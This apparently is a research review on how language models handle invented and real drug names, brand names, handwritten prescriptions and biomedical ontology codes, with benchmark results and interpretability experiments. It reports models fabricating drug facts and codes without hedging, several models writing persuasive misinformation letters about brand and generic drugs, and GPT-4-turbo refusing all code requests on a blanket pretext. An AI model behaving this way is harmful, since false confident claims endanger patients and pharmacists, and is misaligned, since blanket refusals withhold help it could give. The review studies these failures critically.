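Because OLMo's developers publish its training text, the group could count how often each drug name appears in it. Thirty-seven of the 653 names never appear, and 28 appear at least a million times. This spread is not surprising, since many drugs with official names never reach a pharmacy. Serafini and colleagues found that regulators in the United States, Europe or Japan had approved only 19% of 3,456 substances named since 2000.

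More frequent drugs tended to have higher holistic scores, with correlations of 0.17 in the multiple-choice task and 0.19 in the open-ended one. Affix scores tended to fall with frequency in the multiple-choice task (−0.21) but were not significantly related to it in the open-ended task (−0.06). The significant correlations remained after controlling for the probability the model assigned to the right answer for the real name.

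These results fit the idea that a model relies on the ending of a drug's name when its training data contained little about the drug, but the relationships are weak. The results also exclude the "no signal" drugs, which were more than half of the list for OLMo.

The order in which OLMo learned the names suggests the same thing. The group compared saved versions of the model from different stages of training, using 50 affix-dependent and 50 holistic drugs. The model learned associations between endings and drug classes early, and associations that required the full name later. If a drug appears only a few times in the training data, the model may never learn more about it than what its ending implies.

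### No link with how the tokenizer splits the name

A model might find an affix such as -cillin easier to use if its tokenizer keeps the affix in one piece. Mo and colleagues tested this by comparing each drug's affix score with two measures of how the tokenizer split its name.

The group used two measures to compare a tokenizer's split of a drug name with the ideal split. Boundary edit distance counts the changes needed to turn the actual split into the ideal one. The other measure divides the actual number of pieces by the ideal number. For example, if a tokenizer splits ampicillin into amp, ic and illin, and the ideal split is ampi and cillin, the second measure is 3/2 = 1.5. The group correlated both measures with the affix score for OLMo, Qwen and Meditron in both tasks. None of the correlations was significant after correction for the number of tests.

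The models therefore do not seem to rely on the affix merely because of how the tokenizer splits it. They can apparently connect an ending with the right class even when it is split into several tokens. However, the comparison was between different drugs, not different splits of the same drug, and it could have missed a small effect. Meditron is also a further-trained version of Qwen, so the three models probably use only two tokenizers.

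By contrast, Si, Lv and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Structural Knowledge Collapse in Domain-Specific LLMs via Morpheme-Aware KV-Aggregation* that standard tokenizers split specialist terms too finely and disrupt the meaning of their parts. Both claims could be true, since a bad split may reduce what a model gets from a term overall without changing the share that comes from the ending.

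### Where the ending acts inside the network

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer produces an activation for every token, which is a list of numbers that later layers use. Activation patching tests which activations affect the answer. The experimenter runs the model on one prompt, saves a single activation, and inserts it at the same place during a run on a different prompt. If the answer changes, that activation carried relevant information.

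Mo and colleagues ran OLMo on a name like dimiglimto and inserted activations from a run on a name like dimicillin, which has a real drug ending. Any change in the answer then had to come from that ending. They used 168 cases covering 56 affixes and kept only names that the tokenizer split into the same number of pieces, so that the positions lined up.

Inserting activations that carried a real ending had strong effects at the last token of the drug name in roughly layers 2 to 10 of OLMo's 32, and at the last token of the whole prompt, just before the model answers, in later layers. This suggests that the model first combines the pieces of the ending into something like a drug class and then passes the result to the position where it writes its answer. Inserting activations that carried a real front instead had much weaker effects. Qwen showed the same pattern, as did Meditron in the multiple-choice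 task, the only one the group tested it on.

Results from this technique also support dividing the drugs into affix-dependent and holistic ones. For affix-dependent drugs, activations from the invented name with the real ending had almost as much effect as activations from the real name. For holistic drugs, activations from the real name had a clearly larger effect.

The group then trained a method to find a single direction in OLMo's activations that controls the choice between the class definition and "non-existent drug". Pushing the activations along this direction at layer 8 changed the model's preferred answer to "non-existent drug" for 84% of the invented names it had strongly matched to the class definition, and to the class definition for 76% of those it had strongly rejected. Random directions had almost no effect.

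A developer might use such a direction to make a model more sceptical. But the group tested it only on invented names, and using it could also make the model reject real drugs that it identifies by their endings. The direction controls how the model uses an ending, and this may differ from the internal signals of familiarity that other researchers have looked for. All the evidence comes from models with 7 billion parameters, and larger models may work differently.

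### What the replies disclose

When a model accepted an invented drug as real, its reply rarely included a warning to the reader. Mo and colleagues used another model to check for hedges in the open-ended replies from three models that treated the name as a real drug. They counted words such as "may" when these expressed doubt about the drug, as well as any suggestion of a misspelling, request for clarification, or statement that the model was inferring the drug's class from its name.

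| Replies containing a hedge | Real names | Invented, real ending | Fully invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 5.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| Meditron3-7B | 41.9% | 33.6% | 29.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 28.3% | 27.1% | 33.8% |

Between 66% and 98% of the replies that accepted a name like dimicillin contained no hedge. All three models hedged slightly less often about these invented names than about real drug names. Using hedges to detect invented names gives an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.49, which is no better than chance.

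These figures exclude replies that rejected the name, so they do not cover all the doubt the models expressed. But a pharmacist reading a reply that describes dimicillin as a medicine would get no help from the presence or absence of a hedge.

The models' explanations were little better. The group asked OLMo, Qwen and Meditron to justify their multiple-choice answers for 70 affix-dependent drugs and 70 matching invented names. When the models chose the class definition for a real drug, OLMo mentioned the affix in 3 of 56 explanations, Qwen in 3 of 51 and Meditron in 1 of 65. When they chose it for an invented name, where the ending was the only clue, OLMo mentioned the affix in 12 of 26, Qwen in 8 of 41 and Meditron in 2 of 42.

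The replies also made claims that went well beyond the drug's class. Two annotators, one with medical training, checked the claims in 70 replies that had treated an invented drug as real. In 22 replies, every claim matched some real drug, while 33 mixed such claims with fabricated ones and 15 contained only fabrications. Thus 55 replies, or about 79%, contained facts traceable to real drugs, often because the model presented the invented name as another name for an existing medicine. Such replies are especially hard to catch, because a pharmacist who looks up the facts will find that they are true of a real drug.

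The same mixing happened with real drugs. Antazoline is an antihistamine, but OLMo described it as a drug that narrows blood vessels, which is true of naphazoline. WHO's *The use of stems in the selection of International Nonproprietary Names (INN)* (2013) defines -azoline as covering both antihistamines and drugs that narrow blood vessels locally. OLMo then advised against antazoline for allergic eye inflammation and recommended antihistamines instead. Antazoline's affix score was 2.27. A score above 1 means that invented names ending in -azoline generally got a higher probability of "Yes" than antazoline did.

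OLMo correctly inferred the broad class of seliciclib, an experimental cancer drug, from the ending -ciclib, which marks inhibitors of enzymes that control cell division. But it wrongly attributed the MONALISA breast cancer trials, which tested ribociclib, to seliciclib. Mo and colleagues contrast these answers with those for minocycline and zolpidem, two drugs with high holistic scores that OLMo described largely correctly. These four cases are illustrations, so they do not show how often a high affix score leads to a factual error.

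### Whether guessing from the ending is a mistake

Much of this behaviour is defensible. The naming bodies created the endings so that people could infer a drug's class from its name, and the front of the name carries no information, so a model misses nothing by relying on the ending. Ai2 accepts that reliance on affixes "isn't necessarily a problem on its own". An unfamiliar name ending in -cillin might also belong to a drug newer than the model's training text. According to Karet, the US programme named 198 substances in 2018 alone.

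This defence works well for the multiple-choice results. The options did not include "I do not recognise this name", so a model had to choose between the drug class that the name's ending suggests and the claim that no such drug exists, which it could not know. For dimicillin, the penicillin definition is arguably the better answer.

It works less well for the open-ended results. A good reply would say that the ending suggests a penicillin but that the model doesn't recognise the drug. The judge might have counted some such replies as accepting the drug, because its instructions were to do so whenever a reply discussed the name in a medical context. But it would also have counted those replies as hedged, and at most about a third of the accepting replies were hedged. The rest presented the class as known, and many added details about effectiveness or mechanism that can't be inferred from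 a name's ending.

The fault, then, is that the models did not label their inference as one. Bryan and colleagues conclude that most clinicians make little use of the naming system in their daily work and rely on the look and sound of whole words, so few would notice that a confident description of dimicillin could come entirely from its last two syllables. A labelled guess would still be useful to a pharmacist whose patient is allergic to penicillin, and she would know to check it in case the ending was misleading, as it is in stanozolol.

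## Real drugs under brand and generic names

Researchers can test a model with an invented drug, such as dimicillin, or with a real drug under a different name. Most drugs have one generic name and one or more brand names. Tiopronin, for example, has the brand name Thiola. If a model has learned about tiopronin but not that Thiola is the same drug, its answers should get worse when a question uses the brand name, and ideally its confidence would fall too.

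Brand names seldom contain the official affixes, so a model usually can't infer the drug's class from them. People also find brand names hard. *The use of generic versus brand names in (clinical) pharmacology education* cites a test in which only 36% of medical students and doctors did acceptably well at giving the generic names for 20 brands. A suggestive brand name can be worse than an opaque one. *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* (2025) reports that models rely too much on names when identifying the ingredients of Chinese drugs.

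### Swapping names in exam questions

*Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces RABBITS, a set of medical exam questions in which brand names replace generic ones. The researchers took the names from RxNorm, a US catalogue that links brands to generics, and removed brands that are also ordinary words, such as "today" and "perform". A physician then chose one brand for each generic name, which left 525 pairs. A program swapped the names in the questions and answer options.

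Automatically swapping drug names can change what a question means. Some brands contain two drugs when the generic name refers to only one, some are for animals, and some are creams, which don't fit a question about a patient receiving the drug through a vein. Two physicians on the team reviewed the altered questions repeatedly and removed those that had become ambiguous or inconsistent. They kept 378 questions from MedQA and 348 from MedMCQA, a collection of questions from Indian medical entrance exams.

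Across 23 models, accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points on average. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | MedQA, generic names | MedQA, brand names | MedMCQA, generic names | MedMCQA, brand names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.2% | 88.4% | 90.5% | 86.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 85.7% | 83.3% | 86.5% | 79.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 75.1% | 72.8% | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Phi-3-medium | 58.5% | 53.4% | 72.4% | 60.3% |
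| Llama-2-7B | 37.3% | 34.4% | 34.2% | 33.9% |

The drops are modest for the strongest models. GPT-4o answered 21 fewer of the 726 questions correctly. Gemini 1 Pro and the very small Phi-1.5 improved slightly overall. GPT-3.5 scored 97%, well above the stronger GPT-4o. This suggests that GPT-3.5 had memorised the questions or that something went wrong in the test.

These models are now old, and exam scores have risen since. According to Vals AI's *MedQA* page, last updated in April 2026, the best models score about 96%, and the company no longer runs the exam on new releases. The size of the 2024 drop is therefore a poor guide to current models, but its possible causes still matter because they involve ways a model can do well on a question without knowing much about the drug in it.

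### Memorised questions or unfamiliar names

Gallifant and colleagues suspected that test questions had leaked into the models' training text. A model that has memorised a question and its answer can score well without understanding the drug. They searched Dolma, a public collection of training text with about 3 trillion tokens, for eight-token sequences from each question. They found overlaps for 99% of the MedQA test questions and 34% of those in MedMCQA.

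Most models lost more on MedMCQA than on MedQA when the drug names changed, even though MedQA had more leakage and so should have suffered more if a changed name disrupts a memorised question. The group interprets this as leakage protecting the MedQA scores, presumably because a long question is still recognisable after a word or two has changed. They checked this with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained only on Dolma, which scored 31% on MedQA under either set of names and fell from 41% to 38% on MedMCQA.

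The OLMo result is weak evidence because blind guessing would score 25% on MedQA, which left the model's score little room to drop. MedQA questions also typically describe a patient at length, with many clues besides the drug's name, while many MedMCQA questions are a single sentence.

The memorisation account better fits some models with extra medical training. Two medically trained versions of Llama-3-8B scored 80% and 85% on the original questions, compared with 60% for the base model. Their scores fell by 14 and 15 points when the questions used brand names, about twice the base model's loss. Much of their gain seems to have depended on the original wording.

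Leakage could explain why accuracy fell more on one exam than the other, but brand names may also be harder because they are rarer. In Dolma, the median generic name appears 136,682 times and the median brand name 698 times. The averages are much closer, at about 564,000 and 234,000, because a few brands are extremely common. The group did not report whether accuracy fell more on questions with rarer brands, so the study cannot separate the effects of rarity and leakage.

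### Matching two names and using the match

As a control, Gallifant and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to test the models directly on which brand and generic names belong together. The larger models got more than 97% right, so they knew most of the brand names.

This is compatible with the lower exam scores, partly because the matching test is easier. It lists the correct name among the options, so the model only has to recognise it. An exam question can require more steps. For example, it might describe a patient who takes Thiola and has developed protein in the urine, and ask for the likely cause. The model has to connect Thiola with tiopronin without being asked to, recall that tiopronin can damage the kidney's filters, and apply that to the patient. The matching test checks only the first of these steps.

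The altered questions contain about two swapped names each, so a model that fails to match 3% of names could meet an unmatched name in up to about 6% of the questions. That would be enough to explain GPT-4o's losses. If Llama-3-70B matched names as well as the other large models did, however, this would not explain the 11.5 points it lost on MedMCQA. Some of its errors probably came from failing to use a match that it could make when asked.

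A later experiment by much of the same team shows this failure more directly. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) chose 50 drugs, from very common to fairly rare, whose brand and generic names the models could match. They asked five models to write a persuasive letter saying that the brand-name drug had new side effects and that people should take the generic version instead. The request falsely presupposes that the two names refer to different drugs.

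GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrote the letter for all 50 drugs, and Llama-3-8B wrote it for 47. Llama-3-70B refused most often, in 21 cases. When the prompt allowed refusal and also told the model to recall how the two names were related, GPT-4 and GPT-4o both refused 47 of the 50 requests and explained that the drugs were the same. Permission to refuse accounted for much of this, since GPT-4 refused 32 requests and GPT-4o refused 31 with permission alone.

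The group also trained GPT-4o-mini on 300 examples of how to handle such requests, then tested it on cancer drugs that were not in the examples. It refused all 100 requests and gave the correct reason in 79. Before the training, it had refused 12 and given the correct reason in 5. The examples could not have taught it which names belonged to the new drugs, so it must already have known this but not used it.

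The experiment measures whether models comply with a bad request, not whether they know a term. Still, it shows that a model that recognises a name may not use it competently. Even if a pharmacist checks that a model knows Thiola is tiopronin, the model may not use that fact in its next answer.

### Brand names on handwritten prescriptions

South Asia has far more drug brand names than these experiments used. *An Offline Smartphone Check for Drug Interactions and Past Reactions* (2026) describes a dictionary of drugs sold in Bangladesh that lists 27,880 brand names for 1,682 ingredients. About a quarter of the brands are fixed combinations of several ingredients. Many of these names probably rarely appear in any model's training text.

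*RxScribe Bench* (Somil, Saini and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on names of this kind, using 200 handwritten prescriptions collected from outpatient clinics in India. For each prescription, the model received a picture and a form to fill in, with one attempt and no search tool. The form had fields for each medicine's name as written, a corrected name where needed, the active ingredient, the frequency, the duration, the dosage form and whether to take it with meals.

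The model can copy other fields, such as the dose, from the sheet, but it usually has to supply the active ingredient, which corresponds to the generic name, from memory because the doctor has written only the brand name. The scoring program accepts alternative names, different salts of the same drug and any order of ingredients. It skips products whose composition the annotators could not determine.

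Somil and colleagues sort fabrications into three tiers by severity. The most serious tier covers invented medicines and wrong active ingredients, because these can directly harm a patient. The second covers clinical details with no basis on the sheet, such as an invented laboratory test. The third covers invented administrative information, such as the prescriber's details. Each model read every prescription three times, for a total of 600 readings per model.

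| Model | Medicines and ingredients | Clinical details | Administrative details | Empty fields correctly left blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 600 | 790 | 381 | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 530 | 833 | 474 | 83% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 446 | 595 | 325 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 549 | 892 | 770 | 79% |

GPT-5.6 thus averaged one fabrication in the most serious tier per reading, and the other models averaged between 0.74 and 0.92. The published counts combine wrong ingredients with invented medicines, but the group reports that wrong ingredients were more common in its detailed logs. It does not say how many ingredients the models had to name, so readers cannot calculate an error rate from the counts.

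The group attributes most of these errors to gaps in knowledge about drugs, but some may come from misread handwriting. A model that misreads one brand as another with a similar spelling may correctly name the ingredient of the wrong product. The scoring program could still match the misread name to the right line of the prescription and count only the ingredient as invented. Giving the models typed brand names would separate the two causes.

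### When a field could stay blank

The models could leave fields blank. Across the whole form, they did so for 11–14% of the clearly legible fields and 19–24% of the hard-to-read fields that a human had recovered. Somil and colleagues do not give a separate figure for active ingredients, so it is unclear how often the models left the ingredient blank when they didn't know a brand.

The scoring does little to reward such abstention. A blank ingredient is not counted as a fabrication and lowers the overall accuracy score less than a wrong one does, but it still counts as a miss. The scoring cannot have influenced the answers directly, because the models saw only the picture and the form.

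The form itself is a more likely influence. If a prescription has no diagnosis on it, the model can see that and leave the field blank. Ingredients are usually not listed on the prescription, so the model has to judge whether it knows them well enough to fill in the field. GPT-5.6 was the best of the four models at leaving a field blank when the prescription had no entry for it, yet it had the most fabrications in the most serious tier. It apparently did not show the same restraint when it didn't know a drug's ingredients, although it may also have tried to name more ingredients than the others.

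The form also has no column for confidence, so an ingredient given with high confidence looks the same as a guess. Having a field to fill can lead a model to guess an ingredient it can't identify, even when the format allows a blank. The group did not test a version with an explicit "brand not recognised" option, so how much the form adds to the errors is unknown.

The Bangladeshi system avoids the problem by looking brands up in its dictionary instead of relying on a model's memory. If a brand is unknown, the lookup can return no entry instead of a guess, which is what the pharmacist needs. Even a complete dictionary would leave some doubt, because a brand name does not always identify one product. In one of the dictionary's two sources, 93 brand names stood for different ingredients depending on the dosage form. For these, the developers listed all the possible ingredients because they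 considered an unnecessary warning less harmful than a missed one.

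## Ontology and billing codes

Hospitals, insurers and researchers often record a disease or symptom as a code. Many of these codes come from an ontology, a catalogue that links the concepts in a field and gives each one an identifier. In the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), which covers the clinical features of disease, tremor is HP:0001337. The number can't be worked out from the word "tremor", so a model can only produce it from memory or by guessing.

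Codes therefore make it easier to tell memory from inference than drug names do. They also help separate familiarity with a symptom from familiarity with its code, because a model can have learned a great deal about tremor without having learned the code for it. In that case, the model should reply that it knows the symptom but not the code.

### Tremor and TP53

Some codes do carry meaning, such as TP53, the symbol for the gene "tumor protein p53", which anyone who knows the name can nearly reconstruct. The same gene also has an arbitrary identifier, HGNC:11998. In *From memorization to generalization*, Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) asked GPT-4o for both kinds of code. The model gave the right symbol for 98.7% of gene names and the right identifier for 8.5%. Frequency may also explain part of the gap, since the symbols appeared 9,309 times on average in an archive of biomedical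 papers, and the identifiers only about once.

Knowing a term well does not help a model much with its code. Do, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2024), in *Mapping Biomedical Ontology Terms to IDs*, found that HPO terms appear in the same archive 22,255 times on average and their codes once. GPT-4 gave the right code for 8% of the 18,800 terms. Its success correlated at 0.33 with how often the code appeared and at 0.03 with how often the term did. If a model's confidence came from its familiarity with the term, it would be far too confident about the code.

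Models do even worse when a reader starts from the code, for instance by asking what HP:0001337 in a patient's record means. In the tests by Pericharla and colleagues, GPT-4o gave the right code for 8.8% of HPO terms but the right term for 0% of the codes. For the Gene Ontology (GO), which catalogues what genes and proteins do, the figures were 33.3% and 17.0%. An answer had to match the official term exactly, so the scoring may have missed some correct but loosely worded answers. The group attributes the gap to papers usually printing the term before the code, which gives a model that learns by predicting the next token more practice in that order.

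### Wrong codes that look right

In an early large test, *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*, Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues (2024) collected more than 27,000 billing codes that a New York health system had used in a year and gave models the official description of each. GPT-4 did best, returning the exact code for 33.9% of the diagnoses in ICD-10-CM (the current US version of WHO's disease classification), 45.9% of those in the older ICD-9-CM, and 49.8% of the procedures in a third system, CPT. Llama-2 70B did not exceed 3% in any of the three systems.

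GPT-4 was much more accurate on common codes. Its accuracy rose from 33.9% to 75.5% when the group drew 200 ICD-10-CM codes in proportion to how often the hospitals used them. Someone who tries the model on everyday diagnoses could therefore come to trust it too much on rare ones.

Nonexistent codes made up 18.5% of GPT-4's wrong ICD-10-CM codes. The rest were real codes with different meanings, some of them close to the correct one. Mount Sinai's *Despite AI Advancements, Human Oversight Remains Essential* (2024), the press release on the study, gives the example of "nodular prostate without urinary obstruction", for which GPT-4 returned the code for "nodular prostate".

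*Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* (Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues, 2024) ran a similar test on four catalogues: ICD-10, GO, the anatomy ontology Uberon and the general database Wikidata. The three chat models received prompts like "Provide the GO ID for the label", followed by the term and an instruction to write only the ID. Pythia-12B, an older open model, had to complete a sentence instead.

| Catalogue | Pythia-12B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4's errors that were nonexistent codes |
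|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-10 | 0.6% | 6.5% | 24.9% | 37.5% | 30% |
| Gene Ontology | 0.7% | 1.4% | 6.1% | 12.7% | 8% |
| Uberon | 0% | under 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 16% |
| Wikidata | 0% | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 15% |

The ICD-10 figures cover only the 11,494 shorter codes, which stand for broader diagnoses and are probably easier.

Most of the wrong codes were real ones. Among GPT-4's wrong GO answers, 92% were existing codes, whereas a random seven-digit number would match one of GO's about 43,000 concepts less than once in 200 tries. GO codes cluster in certain ranges, so a guess within those ranges would match more often, but GPT-4 still seems to have recalled numbers that belong to other terms. It also reused codes, giving 12,308 different ones for 42,854 terms. Pythia gave only 30 different codes across all 15,543 Uberon questions.

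The wrong GO codes often belonged to related terms. Bombieri and colleagues compared the correct label with the wrong code's label by dividing the number of words they share by the number of distinct words across the two. For example, "kidney development" and "kidney morphogenesis" share one of three distinct words, which gives 0.33. GPT-4's errors averaged 0.34 in GO but only 0.008 in ICD-10. A program that checks whether a code exists would have caught between 8% and 30% of GPT-4's errors, depending on the catalogue.

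To see which codes the models had memorised, the researchers counted the web pages on which Google found a term together with its code. They sorted the terms into 50 groups by this count and compared the counts with the models' accuracy in each group. For GPT-4 the correlation was 0.98 in GO and 0.92 in ICD-10, and in some of the most frequent GO groups it got every code right. These correlations are far higher than the 0.33 that Do and colleagues found, partly because averaging within a group removes differences between individual terms. Frequency predicts a group's accuracy much better than it predicts whether a single answer is right.

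These models are all old, but the problem persists in current ones. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026), published in November, tested leading models on SNOMED CT, a clinical vocabulary with more than 350,000 concepts. Between 20% and nearly 55% of the identifiers they produced did not exist in the catalogue specified in the prompt. The catalogue and task differ from those used in 2024, so the figures do not show how much models have improved.

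About 4.5% of the erroneous codes were once valid but had since been withdrawn. The models also gave codes from national or corporate extensions of SNOMED CT, which have a valid form but do not belong to the core catalogue. Such errors make any measure of confidence harder to interpret, because a model may have seen a withdrawn code many times beside the right term. Its high confidence would then accurately reflect what it had memorized, even though the answer was wrong.

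### Answers that stay the same

These accuracy figures don't show whether the models were less sure of the codes they got wrong. Bombieri and colleagues came closest to testing this by checking whether a code that stays the same when the question changes is more likely to be right. They drew 20 terms from each of the 50 frequency groups in GO and ICD-10 and tested GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pythia on them, leaving out GPT-4 to save money.

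They varied the question in three ways. They repeated it ten times at temperature zero, where temperature is the setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of tokens. They asked it at 11 temperatures from 0 to 1. And they asked it in English, Italian, German, French and Spanish, keeping the term itself in English. For each term they computed

$$\text{prediction invariance}=1-\frac{U-1}{M-1},$$

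where $M$ is the number of times they asked and $U$ the number of different codes that came back. If 11 temperatures produce three different codes, the score is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. A score of 1 means that the code never changed.

Across the 50 groups, the average score correlated with accuracy when the temperature or the language varied.

| Model | GO, temperatures | GO, languages | ICD-10, temperatures | ICD-10, languages |
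|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

No model's consistency across repeated queries at temperature zero correlated significantly with its accuracy. At that setting a model always takes the most probable token, so it returns the same code almost every time, whether that code has a probability of 95% or 15%. A user who gets the same code twice at this setting therefore has no more reason to trust it. For the rarest GO terms, GPT-3.5 was almost perfectly consistent and never right.

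The positive results are limited too, because they compare averages of groups that differ in frequency. Both consistency and accuracy rise with frequency, so the correlations do not measure how likely a single stable code is to be right. The score also ignores how often each code appears. Ten identical answers and one different answer score 0.9, as does a six-to-five split between two codes.

A model can also default to the same wrong answer repeatedly. Soroush and colleagues found that nearly every model's most repeated wrong procedure code was 84120, a urine test for porphyrins, and they could not explain why. A model could keep giving this kind of default answer even when the temperature and language change.

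### Predicting errors from outside

An observer can predict many errors with codes without consulting the model. In *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025) asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B for the codes of 18,988 HPO terms and 4,023 GO terms for parts of the cell. The models gave the right code for about 9% of the HPO terms and 17–18% of the GO terms.

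The group then tried to predict each success or failure from nine features. Four measure exposure: how often the term appears in papers, how often its code does, how many times curators have used the term to describe a disease or protein, and whether they have used it at all. The other five are the term's length, the variety of characters in its code, whether the code begins with three zeros, the term's depth in the catalogue's hierarchy, and whether the term has any narrower terms.

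A logistic regression distinguished right from wrong HPO answers with an AUROC of 0.95 for GPT-4o and 0.94 for Llama. Exposure was the strongest predictor, while the term's length and place in the hierarchy added little. Curators had never used 40.4% of the HPO terms to describe a disease, and the models linked only 0.3% of these terms to the right code, about 23 of 7,700.

The regression is a weaker filter than its AUROC suggests. It classified 95% of GPT-4o's answers correctly, but predicting failure every time would have scored 91%. When it predicted a correct answer, it was right 82% of the time, and it identified 48% of the correct answers.

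About a third of HPO codes begin with 000, including the one for tremor. Surprisingly, the models got these codes right more often, even after the regression controlled for the other features. The effect was negligible in GO. Hier and colleagues suggest that the tokenizers split codes with leading zeros into more predictable pieces, but they did not compare different splits of the same code. Low numbers may instead belong to the oldest and most basic terms. Counts of papers and annotations measure only part of a model's exposure to a term, so the leading zeros could reflect exposure that the other features missed.

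An AUROC of 0.95 is well above the 0.70 to 0.85 that Yona and colleagues consider typical when a model's own confidence signals are used to separate correct factual answers from incorrect ones. The comparison is loose, because the HPO test contains thousands of terms on which failure is almost certain and therefore easy to predict. Hier and colleagues ended their prompt with "Return only the code", which left no room for a hedge, and they recorded only the codes. It is therefore impossible to tell from their data whether the models' stated confidence would have done as well.

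To use the method as a safeguard, a developer must know the right code to count how often it appears in papers, and anyone who knows the code no longer needs the model's answer. The finding is more useful as evidence that a model's knowledge of codes is closely related to its exposure to them, a systematic pattern that the model's confidence could track.

### Refusals without regard to knowledge

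Some models have declined to give codes, but their refusals did not match what they knew. Caufield, Hegde and colleagues (2024), in *Structured Prompt Interrogation and Recursive Extraction of Semantics (SPIRES)*, gave two models a list of 100 random Gene Ontology terms and asked for the identifiers. GPT-3.5-turbo gave 100 identifiers, three of them correct. GPT-4-turbo refused on the grounds that it had no real-time access to databases.

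The refusal avoided a page of false codes, and for most of the 100 terms it was the better response. But the stated reason applies to every code, including those a model has memorised. An earlier GPT-4 gave 12.7% of GO codes correctly in tests by Bombieri and colleagues, so GPT-4-turbo probably withheld some that it could have given. Soroush and colleagues used a GPT-4 version from November 2023, the month OpenAI released the model that refused here, and it answered questions about billing codes. They asked for one code at a time, and the wording or the length of the list may have triggered the refusal.

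In *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Rare Disease Concept Normalization*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, gave the right code for about 20% of HPO terms, mostly common ones such as hypertension. For rarer terms, it sometimes replied that it did not recognise them, sometimes replied that they did not exist and sometimes made up an identifier. Asked about "Vascular dilatation", it accurately replied that it did not recognise the term, but then suggested "Arterial dilation" with the code HP:0012824, which actually stands for "Severity".

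Permission to leave out doubtful terms does not help a model that needs permission to leave out the code. Zhong, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Accuracy of Human Phenotype Ontology Identification*, showed GPT-4o 27 pictures of patients with rare diseases and asked for the most obvious HPO terms with their codes. They told it not to give terms that it could not judge, but it still attached a wrong code in 67 of 117 cases. Their prompt allowed the model to omit a doubtful term but did not mention giving a term without a code.

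### What fine-tuning memorises

Since the model lacks exposure to the terms, a developer could provide it through further training (fine-tuning). Pericharla and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 600 terms from each catalogue, phrasing each question in five ways and going through the set 20 times. They then tested it on the same terms and on 600 others.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after, trained terms | Withheld terms gained | Withheld terms lost |
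|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPO term to code | 0.5% | 21.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| GO term to code | 1.0% | 43.7% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Gene name to identifier | 0% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gene name to symbol | 79.5% | 98.8% | 8.2% | 4.3% |

The model memorised some of the arbitrary codes but learned almost nothing that carried over to others, as one would expect if there is no rule to learn. Gene symbols follow a loose rule, and the training also improved the model's performance on withheld genes.

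In GO, the model gained about seven withheld codes and lost about eight of the ten or so it had known before. These numbers are tiny, but they suggest that learning new codes can displace old ones.

Earlier exposure also affected what the model learned during fine-tuning. The HPO codes it learned had appeared in 2.5 papers on average, compared with 0.6 for those it failed to learn. For GO codes, the averages were 15.0 and 3.1. Fine-tuning is therefore least effective for the codes on which a model most needs help.

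More repetition can overcome this. Wang and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on all 17,066 HPO names, repeating the set 100 times, and it then gave the right code for more than 99% of them. But a single mistyped letter cut its accuracy to 10.2%, and its accuracy on synonyms that were not in the training set was 11.2%. Adding half of the official synonyms to the training set raised accuracy on the other half to 92.7%. In both studies, every training example supplied an answer, so none showed the models how to decline.

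Training works better when the codes have an internal order. ICD-10-CM groups related diseases under the same opening characters, so a model that misses the exact code can still learn the category. *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama 3-70B on synthetic patient notes raised its F1 score for exact codes from 0.18 to 0.70. F1 combines the share of the model's codes that are correct with the share of the correct codes that it finds. The trained model scored 0.86 for the broad category alone. The test notes were new, but many of their codes had probably occurred in training.

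### Looking codes up

The practical solution is to let the model find the term and have an ordinary program look up the code. SPIRES, a method by Caufield and colleagues, uses a language model to extract terms from a text and a search program to match them to ontologies. On the 100 GO terms, it returned 98 correct codes with GPT-3.5-turbo and 97 with GPT-4-turbo, which had refused to supply the codes from memory. The test used official labels word for word, which is the easiest case for a lookup.

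The step before the lookup can still fail. On 100 terms from the disease ontology MONDO, SPIRES got 97 right with GPT-3.5-turbo but only 18 with GPT-4-turbo. Some failures occurred because the model changed the term before the search, as when it shortened "UV-induced skin damage, susceptibility to" to "skin damage". The search program can return a valid code for the shortened term, and the result doesn't show that part of the meaning was lost.

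After the search finds a code, the model can still make mistakes if it has to write the code out itself. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026) reports that some models produced corrupt ICD-10 entries and invented diagnoses even when given reference codes. A program that copies the code directly into the record prevents the corrupt entries but not the invented diagnoses.

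*Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025) describes a method for correcting a model's first code when it is close but wrong. The model proposes a code, a program adds its neighbours in the ICD-10-CM hierarchy, and a verification step picks the codes that fit the patient's notes. The method helps little when the first code is in a different part of the hierarchy from the right one.

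People can also do the checking. In the study by Zhong and colleagues, junior doctors who saw GPT-4o's suggestions and then searched the HPO database described 67.4% of the pictures correctly, compared with 20.4% for doctors who only searched. The suggestions helped even though more than half of the attached codes were wrong, because the doctors could use the names as search terms.

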